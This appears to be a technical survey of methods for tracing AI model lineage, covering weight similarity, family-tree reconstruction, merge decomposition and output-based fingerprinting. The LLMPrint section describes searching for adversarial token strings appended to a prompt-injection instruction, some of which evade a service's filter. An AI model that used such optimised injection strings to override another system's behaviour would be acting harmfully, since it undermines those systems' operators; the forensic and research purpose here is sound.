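K_X = XXᵀ is an m by m table of the similarities between the rows of X, and K_Y is the same for Y. H = I − 11ᵀ/m subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal. CKA is therefore a kind of correlation between the two tables. X and Y can have different numbers of columns, and applying a rotation R to the columns has no effect, because (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

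Ordinary CKA tends to give unrelated matrices a score above zero, so AWM uses a formula that corrects this bias. The correction raised the average fine-tune from 18 to 356 standard deviations above the independent pairs. Zeng and colleagues found that about 100 shared tokens are enough for the matching step, and the whole comparison takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

The AWM paper compares AWM with three earlier methods on its 150 pairs. The table shows how many related models each method detected at a false positive rate of at most 1%. Because 1% of the 90 unrelated pairs is less than one pair, this limit allows no false positives.

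| Method | Fine-tuning | Continued pretraining | Pruning | Expansion into experts | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 60 |
| HuRef | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 52 |
| Standard-deviation curves | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 45 |
| REEF (activations) | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 18 |

The total also includes ten models with reinforcement learning and ten that developers had extended to images or sound.

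AWM's independent pairs averaged below 0.5% similarity, and the highest-scoring pair, two versions of OpenLLaMA, reached 1.5%. Most related pairs, but not all, scored far higher. Zeng and colleagues report the difficult cases in standard deviations from the average for independent pairs, which convert to about 38% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B against its base and only about 4% for Llama 3.2 1B against Llama 3 8B. An examiner who required 50% similarity would miss both relationships.

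That 4% is 12 standard deviations above the average for independent pairs, but it would be a mistake to turn that distance into a tiny p-value. The OpenLLaMA pair is about four standard deviations above the same average, which would be very unusual among 90 draws from a bell curve. The 90 pairs also come from only 20 models, so many of them share a model.

### Comparing activations

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies ordinary CKA to the models' activations. It gives both models the same 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and records the activations at a chosen layer. Each sample becomes one row of X for one model and the matching row of Y for the other, so nothing needs aligning, and the models can have different widths.

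In the original REEF experiments, derivatives of Llama 2 7B had an average similarity of 0.96 to it, while unrelated models averaged 0.24. REEF similarity scores also stayed high after some large changes to a model. Wang and colleagues measured 0.998 for Llemma and 0.93 for Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B.

REEF scored independent pairs much higher in the AWM study, with averages of 42% for models with 7 billion weights and 47% for those with 13 billion. Llama 1, Llama 2 and two versions of OpenLLaMA do not share weights, yet all six pairs among them scored between 92% and 96%. OpenLLaMA's developers tried to reproduce Llama using similar public data, which probably explains why the models represent the same questions in similar ways. A high REEF score is therefore better evidence of similar training than of descent.

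REEF's AUROC was 0.778 over all 150 pairs but 0.508, about the same as guessing, for models expanded into mixtures of experts. Wang and colleagues had measured 0.999 for one such model, Camelidae. Its developers used a parameter-efficient method, so they may have changed the original model much less.

### Refusal directions

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, also use activations, but only those related to refusing harmful requests. They give a model about 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones and average the activations at the final token. For each layer l, the refusal direction is

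rₗ = (hₗ − sₗ) / ‖hₗ − sₗ‖,

where hₗ is the average for harmful prompts and sₗ the average for harmless ones. They average these directions over the middle 90% of layers, rescale the result to length 1, and compare models by cosine similarity.

The method assigned all 76 derivatives of six model families to the correct family. The models' widths alone rule out most wrong answers, which makes this result less impressive. Among the study's seven base models, Llama 3.1 8B shares its width only with Mixtral, Llama 3.1 70B shares its width only with Falcon-40B, and the other three each have a unique width. HuRef and REEF also made no mistakes in a smaller comparison with 48 derivatives.

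The 76 derivatives were quantized copies, adapters, fine-tunes and merges. Xu and Sheng separately tested one pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had a similarity of only about 0.3 to other models in the family. Two models edited to stop refusing requests scored about 0.5. These scores are still well above those of the independent pairs, which were all within about 0.03 of zero. Xu and Sheng did not test models with added layers or trillions of tokens of further training.

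An examiner can infer little about refusal itself from the low background. Independent models have no common order for their positions, so even two that refused exactly the same requests would probably score near zero. The method therefore does not solve the reordering problem, and an examiner would have to align the models first.

### Models from the same series

Chen and colleagues argue that earlier fingerprints fail in some lineage cases. They compare 27 pairs of independent models with 10 pairs from the same series, such as Llama 2 7B and 13B. The standard-deviation curves distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.655. AWM's reported AUROC was 0.256, worse than guessing, although the AUROC calculated from the individual scores in the study's tables is about 0.72. HuRef could not compare the same-series pairs because the models in each pair differ in depth. AWM and the standard-deviation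 curves both perfectly separated same-series pairs from pairs with a shared base model.

A score near zero for Llama 2 7B and 13B is correct for an examiner tracing descent, because neither model descends from the other. AWM gave a high score to only one of the ten same-series pairs, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B (0.67). That score is also correct if Mixtral is an expansion of Mistral-7B, as Zeng and colleagues class it.

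The new study's measure, Trace, reached an AUROC of 0.850 on the same task. It correlates two models' layer-by-layer curves of a single value per matrix, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. This value equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so when the entries average about zero, it is the standard deviation times a constant. The improvement over HonestAGI's curves therefore probably comes from including the MLP matrices.

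Trace scores averaged 0.31 for independent pairs and 0.65 for same-series pairs, and were at least 0.997 for models with a shared base. A middling score may help identify who built a model, but it is not evidence of copying. Some results also need checking. For example, adding very slight random noise to the weights cut the Mistral–Mixtral score from 0.87 to 0.43, even though noise that small should hardly affect a sum of squares.

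For models with a shared base, where Trace is always close to 1, Chen and colleagues measure how far the main singular directions have rotated. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on increasing portions of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instruction examples. Alignment with the base fell from 0.976 with a tenth of the data to 0.889 with all of it. However, converting Qwen2.5-7B to four bits, with no training, reduced its alignment to 0.357. An examiner therefore has to rule out quantization before treating low alignment as a sign of extensive fine-tuning.

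## Finding the parent, the direction of descent and the ingredients of a merge

Unlike a similarity score, dates can often show which of two models came first, as they did for Llama 2 and Miqu-70B. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found that the parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented parent-child pairs on the Hub.

That still leaves over 1,000 exceptions. An upload time also shows only when someone published a model, not when they trained it. A developer who obtained a model privately could publish a derivative before the original came out. If the dates are in dispute, the examiner needs evidence of direction from the weights themselves.

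### Building a family tree from weights

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen developed a method called MoTHer (Model Tree Heritage Recovery), which has four steps:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of models. For full fine-tuning, this is the Euclidean distance between matching matrices, averaged over the layers. For LoRA, it is the highest rank that the difference between the two models reaches in any layer.
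2. Use these distances to cluster the models into families.
3. Give each model a direction score, which predicts the parent in each pair.
4. Within each family, find the tree with the lowest total cost.

The direction score is the kurtosis of the weights, summed over layers:

k = Σₗ E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])².

Here w stands for the weights in layer l and μ for their mean. A layer with many extreme values has high kurtosis. The researchers found that the score rises almost steadily during broad training (generalization) and falls during training on a narrow task (specialization). They suggest that diverse data pushes more weights to unusual values, while a narrow task needs less variety. They also tried variance, skewness and entropy, but only kurtosis changed consistently in one direction.

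The penalty for a link from parent to child is the distance between the two models, plus 0.3 times the average distance if the direction scores point the other way.

This example uses four models with invented distances and scores. A is the base, B and D are fine-tunes of A, and C is a fine-tune of B.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to A | – | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Distance to B | 4 | – | 3 | 12.6 |
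| Distance to C | 5 | 3 | – | 13 |
| Distance to D | 12 | 12.6 | 13 | – |
| Direction score | 41 | 40 | 38 | 36 |

The distances follow Pythagoras's theorem (3² + 4² = 5²) because separate fine-tuning runs tend to move the weights in unrelated directions. This is also why C is closer to its parent than to its grandparent.

The links B–C, A–B and A–D connect all four models with the smallest total distance, 3 + 4 + 12 = 19. Distances alone can't identify the root, since the total is 19 whichever model is the root. The average distance is about 8.3, so each link that runs from a lower score to a higher one adds a penalty of 2.5. With A as the root, no link is penalized and the total stays at 19. It rises to 21.5 with B or D as the root and to 24 with C, so MoTHer picks A. In a large family, the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm finds the tree with the lowest total without trying every tree.

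If B's score were 42 instead of 40, the tree with the lowest total would have B as the root and A as its child. A small error in one score can therefore reverse a link.

### MoTHer's accuracy

The researchers tested MoTHer on over 500 models, mostly Vision Transformers (a type of image-recognition network) that they had fine-tuned themselves. They counted a link as correct only if it joined the right models in the right direction. Accuracy was 100% for LoRA models with varying ranks, 96% for LoRA models with one fixed rank and 94% for full fine-tuning. It was 90% on each of five trees that mixed LoRA with full fine-tuning, and 79% on a tree of 121 models with five levels.

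In these tests MoTHer also received the number of families and a label saying whether each model came from generalization or specialization, which an examiner may not know. Relying on the label is a serious weakness because the wrong one reverses the direction rule, and either label seems defensible for a model with very long further training, such as Code Llama. For the released image generators Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5, the researchers chose "generalization" because each version was a better general-purpose model. MoTHer recovered three of the four links, but wrongly placed version 1.4 below 1.3 instead of beside it.

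MoTHer has done much worse on released language models. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 176 of them from 16 families. Kurtosis identified the parent in 74.4% of parent-child pairs. Where the child had been through reinforcement learning or similar preference training, the figure was only 53.3%, little better than guessing. MoTHer's full procedure found the base model in three of the 16 families.

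Finding the links between models seems easier than finding their direction. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) built 25 small trees of language models by fine-tuning, and a tree reconstructed from weight distances contained every true link. Their own method doesn't use weights and infers direction from how well each model predicts the fine-tuning data. It found the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% with similar ones.

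### Using a third model to find the parent

Li and colleagues infer the direction of descent by adding a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose an examiner wants to know which of A and B in the table is the parent, and uses D as the witness. The changes from A to B and from A to D are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. The changes from B to A and from B to D both undo B's fine-tuning, so they partly align, with a cosine of 4/12.6, or 0.32. The examiner picks A as the parent because the cosine is lower when starting from A.

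In general, let ρ be the cosine between the child's update and the witness's, and let λ be the length of the child's update divided by the length of the witness's. Then the two cosines are

from the parent: ρ
from the child: (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ).

The test gives the right answer if ρ < λ/2. It can fail if the child has barely changed or if the two fine-tunes moved in similar directions.

With one witness, the test found the right parent in 95.3% of decisions on the 176 language models. Averaging over every available witness raised this to 99.4%. A variant that compares the updates' main singular directions reached 100% with all witnesses and also found the base model in all 16 families.

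However, the witness has to branch off from the parent. Suppose the examiner uses C, the fine-tune of B, as the witness. From A, the paths to B and C have a cosine of 0.8. From B, the paths to A and C are perpendicular, so the test wrongly identifies B as the parent of A. The test finds the model where the branches meet, which may not be the oldest. In most of the tested families, which consisted of a base model and its direct fine-tunes, the branches meet at the oldest model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the method on more complex lineages.

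### The Model Atlas

A family tree can't represent merges, so Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues use a directed acyclic graph in their Model Atlas, a network of one-way links without loops in which a model can have several parents. The atlas can store information about each model, such as its licence and accuracy, and about each link, such as the data and method used in fine-tuning. An examiner who finds a problem in one model can follow the links to every model that may have inherited it.

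The first version, built from documented links, shows about 63,000 models. To fill in undocumented regions, the researchers compare 100 sampled neurons from each model and process the models in order of upload time. They use four rules based on patterns in the documented part of the Hub:

- If several models have identical weights, only one of them can be a parent.
- Quantized models have no children. This is true of 99.41% of the documented ones.
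- If a model's nearest neighbours by weight are also close in upload time, treat them as successive checkpoints from one training run and link the model to the nearest earlier one. Otherwise, treat them as variants of a single parent and link the model to the oldest of these neighbours.
- If a merge's model card lists its parents, use that list.

These rules were tested on three documented families. The last column shows the accuracy of assigning every model to its family's most common parent.

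| Family | Atlas rules | MoTHer | Most common parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.9% | 32.8% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.4% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 85.1% | 50.5% | 36.8% |

Much of the improvement on Llama came from the rule about quantized models. Without it, accuracy fell to 36.6%, probably because a quantized copy is almost exactly as close to the original's children as the original is.

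The rules may be less accurate on undocumented models, which are the ones the atlas is meant to place. Someone hiding a model's origin is also less likely to follow the usual patterns. Another problem is that some parents have been deleted. Of 33,870 models that others listed as a source, 1,612 were no longer on the Hub, including a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that 3,038 models still referred to. If someone uploads a deleted parent again, its new date makes it look newer than its children. Because about a fifth of the links are wrong even on documented families, the atlas is useful for deciding which models to examine but not for accusing a particular uploader.

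The atlas can represent a merge, but it relies on the model card to identify its parents. If the card doesn't list them, the examiner has to work them out from the weights.

### Why a merge is nearly a weighted average

A merge's parents are easy to identify if they are unrelated. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen averaged pairs of independently trained image models, fine-tuned the merged models and compared them with fine-tunes of each original model. Merges of the ImageNet and DINO models had average cosines of 0.976 and 0.192 with their two parents and about zero with the third model. The comparison identified both parents of every merge. Each parent had contributed half of the merge despite the unequal cosines, so the cosines do not measure the proportions.

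Most merges of language models combine fine-tunes of one base, so every candidate has a cosine close to 1. Bin Adil and Aamir use a different approach, which depends on merges being almost linear. The standard recipe, which adds scaled task vectors to a base, can be rearranged as

W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀)
  = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)W₀ + λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂.

This is a weighted average of the base and the two parents, with shares that add up to one.

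Another popular recipe, slerp (spherical linear interpolation), moves from one parent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line:

W = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] W₁ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] W₂,

where θ is the angle between the parents and t is the position along the arc. The sine of a small angle is almost equal to the angle itself, so for similar parents the shares are close to 1 − t and t. With a cosine of 0.99 and t = 0.5, each share is 0.501 instead of 0.5.

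DARE and TIES edit the task vectors before adding them. DARE deletes changes at random and scales up the rest. With a density of 0.6, each change δ has a 60% chance of surviving as δ/0.6, so its average is still δ, but individual entries are typically off by about 0.8δ. TIES discards changes whose sign conflicts with the sign chosen for that entry. Bin Adil and Aamir expect the errors from TIES to average out too. That seems less certain than for DARE because TIES does not delete changes at random, but it should matter little if the parents' changes mostly have the same signs.

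### Recovering the shares

modelDNA samples the same positions in every model, so a merge's sample is the same mixture as the full model. The examiner could try to find the shares by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared difference between the merge and the mixture. But the parents are almost identical, so very different shares produce nearly the same model. If two parents of equal length have a cosine of 0.9999, a small error in the data can shift the split between them about 141 times as far as it shifts their total.

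Bin Adil and Aamir fix the total at one. Let y be the merge's sample, x₀ the base's, and x₁ and x₂ the parents'. If α₁ and α₂ are the parents' shares, the base's share has to be 1 − α₁ − α₂, so

y ≈ (1 − α₁ − α₂)x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂,

and subtracting x₀ from both sides gives

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀).

The regression now uses each parent's difference from the base, called its task vector. Task vectors are usually close to perpendicular, so the examiner can estimate each parent's share almost independently.

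For example, take a base of (10, 10, 10), parents of (11, 10, 10) and (10, 11, 10), and a merge of (10.6, 10.3, 10). The parents have a cosine similarity of 0.997. Subtracting the base leaves (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) for the parents and (0.6, 0.3, 0) for the merge. The merge is therefore 0.6 first parent, 0.3 second parent and 0.1 base.

The subtraction makes the calculation more stable, but it adds no information about how to divide the total between the parents. The split is still unreliable if their task vectors are nearly parallel, and modelDNA warns when the correlation between two of them exceeds 0.95.

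### Deciding whether a model is a merge

A good reconstruction does not show that a model is a merge, because almost any mixture of close relatives will resemble it. modelDNA instead measures how much the mixture improves on the best single candidate:

gain = 1 − (error left by the mixture) / (error left by the best single candidate).

An exact merge has a gain near 1, and one that was fine-tuned afterwards has a gain of about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tune that shares a base with one of the candidates has a gain of about 0.25, so modelDNA reports a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30.

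Bin Adil and Aamir attribute the 0.25 to chance improvements from adding an irrelevant parent, but geometry may explain it. Suppose the suspect and two candidates are separate fine-tunes of one base, with perpendicular updates of length 1. The squared distance from the suspect to either candidate is 1 + 1 = 2. The midpoint between the candidates is closer, at 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. If the tool uses squared errors, the relative gain is (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25, even though neither candidate is a parent.

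By the same calculation, three such candidates would give a gain of 0.33, which is enough to cause a false report of a merge. Including the base among the single candidates should prevent this, because the base's squared distance from the suspect is only 1, which is less than that of any average of the three.

### Three models with published histories

NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, which the configuration on its Hugging Face page names as OpenPipe's mistral-ft-optimized-1218 and NeuralHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. NeuralHermes's share of the attention matrices starts at 0 in the first layer, passes through 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, and reaches 1 in the last layer, with intermediate values for the layers in between. Its share of the MLP matrices follows the opposite curve, from 1 to 0.

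modelDNA reported a merge with overall shares of 0.644 and 0.356 and a gain of 0.78. Both published curves average 0.5, so the uneven split probably arises because layers where the parents differ more have a greater effect on the fit. The layer-by-layer results are more informative. They matched the published attention curve with a correlation of 0.999 and the MLP curve with 0.970. The only visible MLP error was in the first layer, where the parents are nearly identical and the data can't determine the shares.

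Monarch-7B combines three closely related models using DARE and TIES. *Monarch-7B*, by the Hugging Face user mlabonne, gives their shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, so its largest error was 0.011. Guessing one third for each parent would have been off by at most 0.033, so this test is easier than it sounds.

The tool nevertheless labelled the result ambiguous. DARE's random deletions left so much noise that the gain was only 0.219, below the threshold of 0.30. Two of the parents' task vectors also had a correlation of 0.987, which triggered the warning about the split. With a lower threshold, the tool would have caught this merge but also reported some ordinary fine-tunes as merges.

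For AlphaMonarch-7B, Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool Monarch-7B and two decoys as candidates. It assigned Monarch a share of 1.000 and each decoy about zero, and reported a single parent. In an earlier attempt, the candidates had included more distant ancestors but not Monarch. The tool divided the shares among those ancestors, giving one 0.44, but did not report a merge because the gain was low. The shares looked like the proportions of a merge but reflected only shared ancestry.

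The corrected list still lacked AlphaMonarch's parent. Bin Adil and Aamir describe Monarch as the immediate ancestor, but mlabonne, in *AlphaMonarch-7B*, gives the parent as NeuralMonarch-7B, which is a fine-tune of Monarch according to mlabonne's *NeuralMonarch-7B* card. The tool had therefore identified the grandparent. A share of 1.000 shows only that Monarch explains the suspect better than the two decoys do. Adding NeuralMonarch to the candidates would be a simple check, since the true parent should leave a smaller error than Monarch.

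## Tracing a model from its outputs alone

When a suspect model is available only through a website or an API, the examiner has to test whether its answers resemble the alleged parent's answers to the same prompts more closely than an unrelated model's would.

### Counting matching tokens

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that needs only the first token of each reply:

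1. Choose random short prompts whose next word is hard to predict. "To be or not to" is useless because nearly every model continues it with "be".
2. Send the prompts to the suspect, the candidate parent and several control models, which are similar in purpose but known not to be the suspect's ancestors. Record each model's likeliest next token.
3. Count how often the suspect agrees with the candidate and with each control.
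4. Use a z-test to check whether the suspect agrees with the candidate more often than with every control.

If a and b are two agreement rates, each measured on T prompts, and p is their average, then

z = (a − b) / √(2p(1 − p)/T).

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 60% of 1,000 prompts and with a control on 40%. Then p is 0.5 and the denominator is 0.0224, so z = 0.20/0.0224, or about 8.9, and a gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

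With ten controls there are ten comparisons, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The correction matters less than usual for a single candidate, because a match requires passing all ten comparisons and a lucky result against one control is not enough.

The closest control matters most. If it agrees with the suspect on 57% of prompts, z is 1.4 with 1,000 prompts, and the test finds no match. With 3,000 prompts and the same percentages, z is 2.4, and the test classifies the suspect as derived from the candidate. The extra prompts make it clearer that the candidate is more similar to the suspect than the control is, but they don't show that descent is the reason.

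This probably explains why precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, fell from 95% to 92% when the test used 2,000 prompts instead of 500 on a collection of 383 derivatives of small models. Recall, the share of true derivations found, rose from 56% to 77%. With 3,000 prompts, the test reached 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall across this collection and another of larger models. When the examiner already suspected a particular parent, precision was close to 100%, since a false match would have to involve that model.

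### The choice of control models

Nikolić and colleagues also ran the test with only four randomly chosen controls. Precision fell to 55% for the larger models, which were all general-purpose, and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised models for fields such as medicine and programming. If the suspect and the candidate both write code and the controls do not, similarities common to all coding models will look like inheritance. If a control itself descends from the candidate, its outputs will match the suspect's nearly as often as the candidate's do, and the test will miss a real relationship.

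A raw agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret. Two models that the researchers counted as separate base models agreed on 64% of random prompts, more than the suspect and its candidate parent in the example above. Choosing prompts on which the base models tend to disagree cut their agreement to 16% and let the test reach its usual accuracy with about 500 prompts instead of 3,000.

Even with better prompts, similar outputs do not establish that one model's weights were derived from another's. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) shows that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its actual derivative. Distillation can also make outputs similar.

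### Family trees from outputs

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapt a method that geneticists use to compare populations. They treat a piece of unfinished text as a gene and the possible continuations as its variants. If P₁(a|g) is the probability that the first model continues text g with a, the similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)²),

where each sum runs over all the texts and continuations. This is the cosine similarity of the two models' lists of probabilities. For example, suppose that after "The sky was" one model writes "blue" three times in four and "grey" once, while another does the reverse. Then S = 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. The distance between the models is −ln S, or 0.51, and a standard algorithm called neighbour joining turns a table of such distances into a tree.

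Models with different tokenizers may split the same word differently, so PhyloLM compares the first four characters of each continuation instead of the first token. It samples 32 continuations of each of 128 texts from mathematics or programming datasets, which takes 4,096 short queries per model.

For five descendants of Mistral-7B with published histories, PhyloLM built the correct tree from the mathematics texts. With the programming texts, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place. On 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly grouped models by family, but it mixed Pythia, OPT and Falcon together. Yax and colleagues note that the developers of these three had all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Models can therefore appear on the same branch because they were trained on the same data.

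Neighbour joining also assumes that common ancestors are extinct, so it puts every model at the tip of a branch, even a parent such as Mistral-7B that belongs at a fork. Chat services add hidden text to each prompt, so two models given the same prompt may be continuing different text. Only 14 of the 45 closed models accepted plain text to continue, and the rest needed a separate tree.

### How closely shared data resembles shared ancestry

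*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measures the similarity of models whose relationship is already known. It gives each model the same 250 prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and lists the 20 most likely next tokens for each prompt. The score for two models is the Jaccard index of their lists, averaged over the prompts. Some models favour the same common tokens whatever the prompt, so *TokenPrint* also computes an excess score, which subtracts the overlap between lists for different prompts.

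| How the two models are related | Raw score | Excess score | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on the same data | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Fine-tune and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Two sizes from one family | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No known connection | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

The three Pythia sizes in the top row are independent models, yet they are at least as similar to each other as the fine-tunes are to their bases. A common architecture doesn't explain this. RWKV-4-Pile has a very different design from Pythia but the same training data, and their excess similarity was 0.43 at the final output, compared with 0.15 for unrelated pairs.

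The three fine-tunes in the second row, which DeepSeek trained heavily on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model, are less similar to their bases than many fine-tunes are. By comparison, Qwen2.5-32B and its ordinary chat version had a raw score of 0.81. In this set of models, shared data alone could explain a score between 0.4 and 0.5, but not one as high as 0.81.

The scores in the table come from a layer near the end of each model, which a remote examiner can't see. The final output works slightly better. Its AUROC for distinguishing pairs of models from the same family from other pairs was 0.90, and 0.87 with only the five most likely tokens, which some interfaces reveal.

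Wu and colleagues then searched 33 candidates for the bases of five R1 distillations. The true base ranked first for one model and second for the other four. For two of those four, the chat version of the true base ranked first. Wu and colleagues sensibly recommend TokenPrint for narrowing down a list of candidates, not as proof of a particular parent.

TokenPrint reportedly beat a measure based on PhyloLM, with an AUROC of 0.942 against 0.765 on 26 models. But that measure sums the square roots of products of probabilities, which is not PhyloLM's formula, so the result doesn't show how PhyloLM itself would have done.

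### Prompts optimised for one base model

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) designs prompts that should produce distinctive responses from a particular base model and its derivatives. Prompt injection means overriding a model's normal behaviour with carefully chosen text. The paper's method, LLMPrint, starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and adds a string of tokens found by a search algorithm. The search requires access to the base model's weights, but not the suspect model's.

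For each prompt, the researchers pick a pair of tokens and search for a string that makes the base model slightly prefer one of them. The search tries to minimise

L = −log σ(z₊ − z₋) + α|z₊ − z₋| + β max(0, log Σ exp(zₖ) − z₊).

Here z₊ and z₋ are the model's scores for the preferred token and the other token in the pair, zₖ are its scores for the remaining tokens, σ is the logistic function, and α and β are adjustable weights. The first term rewards the preference, the second keeps it small, and the third stops other tokens from crowding out the pair. A small preference is close to arbitrary, so an unrelated model is unlikely to share it. But fine-tuning can reverse it fairly easily, so LLMPrint uses about 300 prompts.

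The examiner counts how many of the preferences the suspect shares. The threshold for a match is μ + zσ, where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the same count for unrelated models, and z sets how strict the test is. If the service returns only text, the examiner must repeat each prompt about 100 times to estimate which token is more likely, which takes about 30,000 queries in all.

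The researchers tested five base models with 463 fine-tunes and about 230 quantized copies. These are the ranges across the five:

| Access to the suspect | Fine-tunes detected | Quantized copies detected | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 90–97% | 88–96% | 0.6% |
| Text only | 87–96% | 81–98% | 1.5% |

An earlier method, TRAP, optimises prompts to make the base model produce a specific string. It detected 60% of Llama 3 8B fine-tunes with a false positive rate of 50%, while LLMPrint detected 94% with no false positives.

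LLMPrint's false positive rates are less impressive than they look because the unrelated models for each base were all derivatives of the other four bases. Hundreds of comparisons therefore covered only four other families. None was designed to test an independent model trained on the same data, which causes problems for other output tests.

Hu and colleagues attribute the missed derivatives mainly to damage from further training, though damaged models still count as derivatives. The missed Mistral fine-tunes had lost about 20 percentage points on a standard benchmark, but the missed derivatives of DeepSeek's model had lost only about five.

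LLMPrint's odd-looking prompts might also alert the service. A filter for improbable text blocked about a fifth of them, though the rest detected almost as many derivatives. *SetPrint* (2026) describes a method that needs no such search. It modifies a set of queries and compares how each model's responses change.

### Using the order of the training data

To avoid the problem of shared data, Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether a model's predictions reflect the order of another model's training data. Language models predict text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their data, so which texts come late is random, and independent models should not share this pattern even if they learned from the same texts. A model that predicts one training run's late texts unusually well has probably inherited something from that run.

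The test has four steps:

1. Sample sequences from the alleged parent's training data and note when each one appeared in training.
2. Find the log-probability that the suspect assigns to each sequence.
3. Subtract the log-probability from an independent reference model, since some texts are easier to predict than others.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the result and the training order.

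The correlation gives a p-value through the same t-distribution as in the layer-by-layer independence test. The correlation is usually small, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. A correlation of 0.01 gives t = 10 with a million sequences, but only 0.3 with 1,000.

The researchers tested 41 public fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models. All 12 OLMo fine-tunes had p-values below 10⁻⁴, and nine were below 10⁻¹³. Of the 29 Pythia fine-tunes, 25 had p-values of at most 10⁻⁸. The other four all came from the smallest base model, which has 1.4 billion weights, and three of them had become much worse at predicting the original training text. The test also exposed a probable labelling error. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on data with duplicate texts removed, but the model matched the order of the version that still contained duplicates, with a p-value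 of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

The test works only if the parent's developer shuffled the training data and kept a record of the order, or enough information to reconstruct it. The record can cover just a random sample of texts, with the training step for each. Few developers publish even that, so an outside examiner usually needs the developer's cooperation. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of a less sensitive part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

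The developer's record of the training order should also predate the dispute. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could query the suspect model, sort some texts by the probability it assigns them, and present the result as the training order. Publishing a hash of the true order when the developer's model is released would prevent this.

A low p-value links the suspect model to a training order, but not always to one set of weights. Pythia models of different sizes share the same order, for example, so the test can't identify which size a derivative came from. A student distilled from the alleged parent might also inherit a trace of the order.

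Many services do not return probabilities for text that the user supplies. The researchers found that they could estimate the probabilities roughly from the suspect's predicted tokens and still get low p-values. They also tried two methods for cases where the examiner has only some text and can't query the model that wrote it:

- Count the eight-token phrases that the text shares with each batch of training data, and correlate the counts with the order of the batches. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens of text and 0.025 with 1.28 million, so this is no use for a few social media posts.
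- Repeat the last part of the parent's training several times with the data in a different order, and check whether the original model predicts the text better than the retrained ones do. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model and two retrained versions, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06.

Retraining takes a lot of compute. In experiments with very small models, this second method also became ineffective once someone had fine-tuned the suspect model on a number of documents equal to 1% of those in its pretraining data.

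### Conversations that alter a fingerprint

An examiner who has only a transcript, or who is checking a service in normal use, may have to identify a model from the middle of a long conversation. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tested this on 24-turn conversations between two small models. Its classifier had an AUROC of 0.880 on the opening turns but 0.775 on passages extending past the sixth turn.

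Identification is harder still if the model changes partway through a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies resellers that advertise an expensive model but switch to a cheaper one after the first four turns. Each request includes the whole conversation so far, so later turns cost more, and switching halfway through an eight-turn conversation saves 52–61% of the bill. The new model picks up the style of the earlier replies. A classifier recognised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as a substitute for Claude Sonnet 5.5 97% of the time when DeepSeek had written all the replies, but only 72% of the time after a switch. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%.

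Training the classifier on switched conversations raised detection to 83% for DeepSeek and 62% for Haiku. Detection stayed at 55% for MiniMax M3, which was not in the training data.

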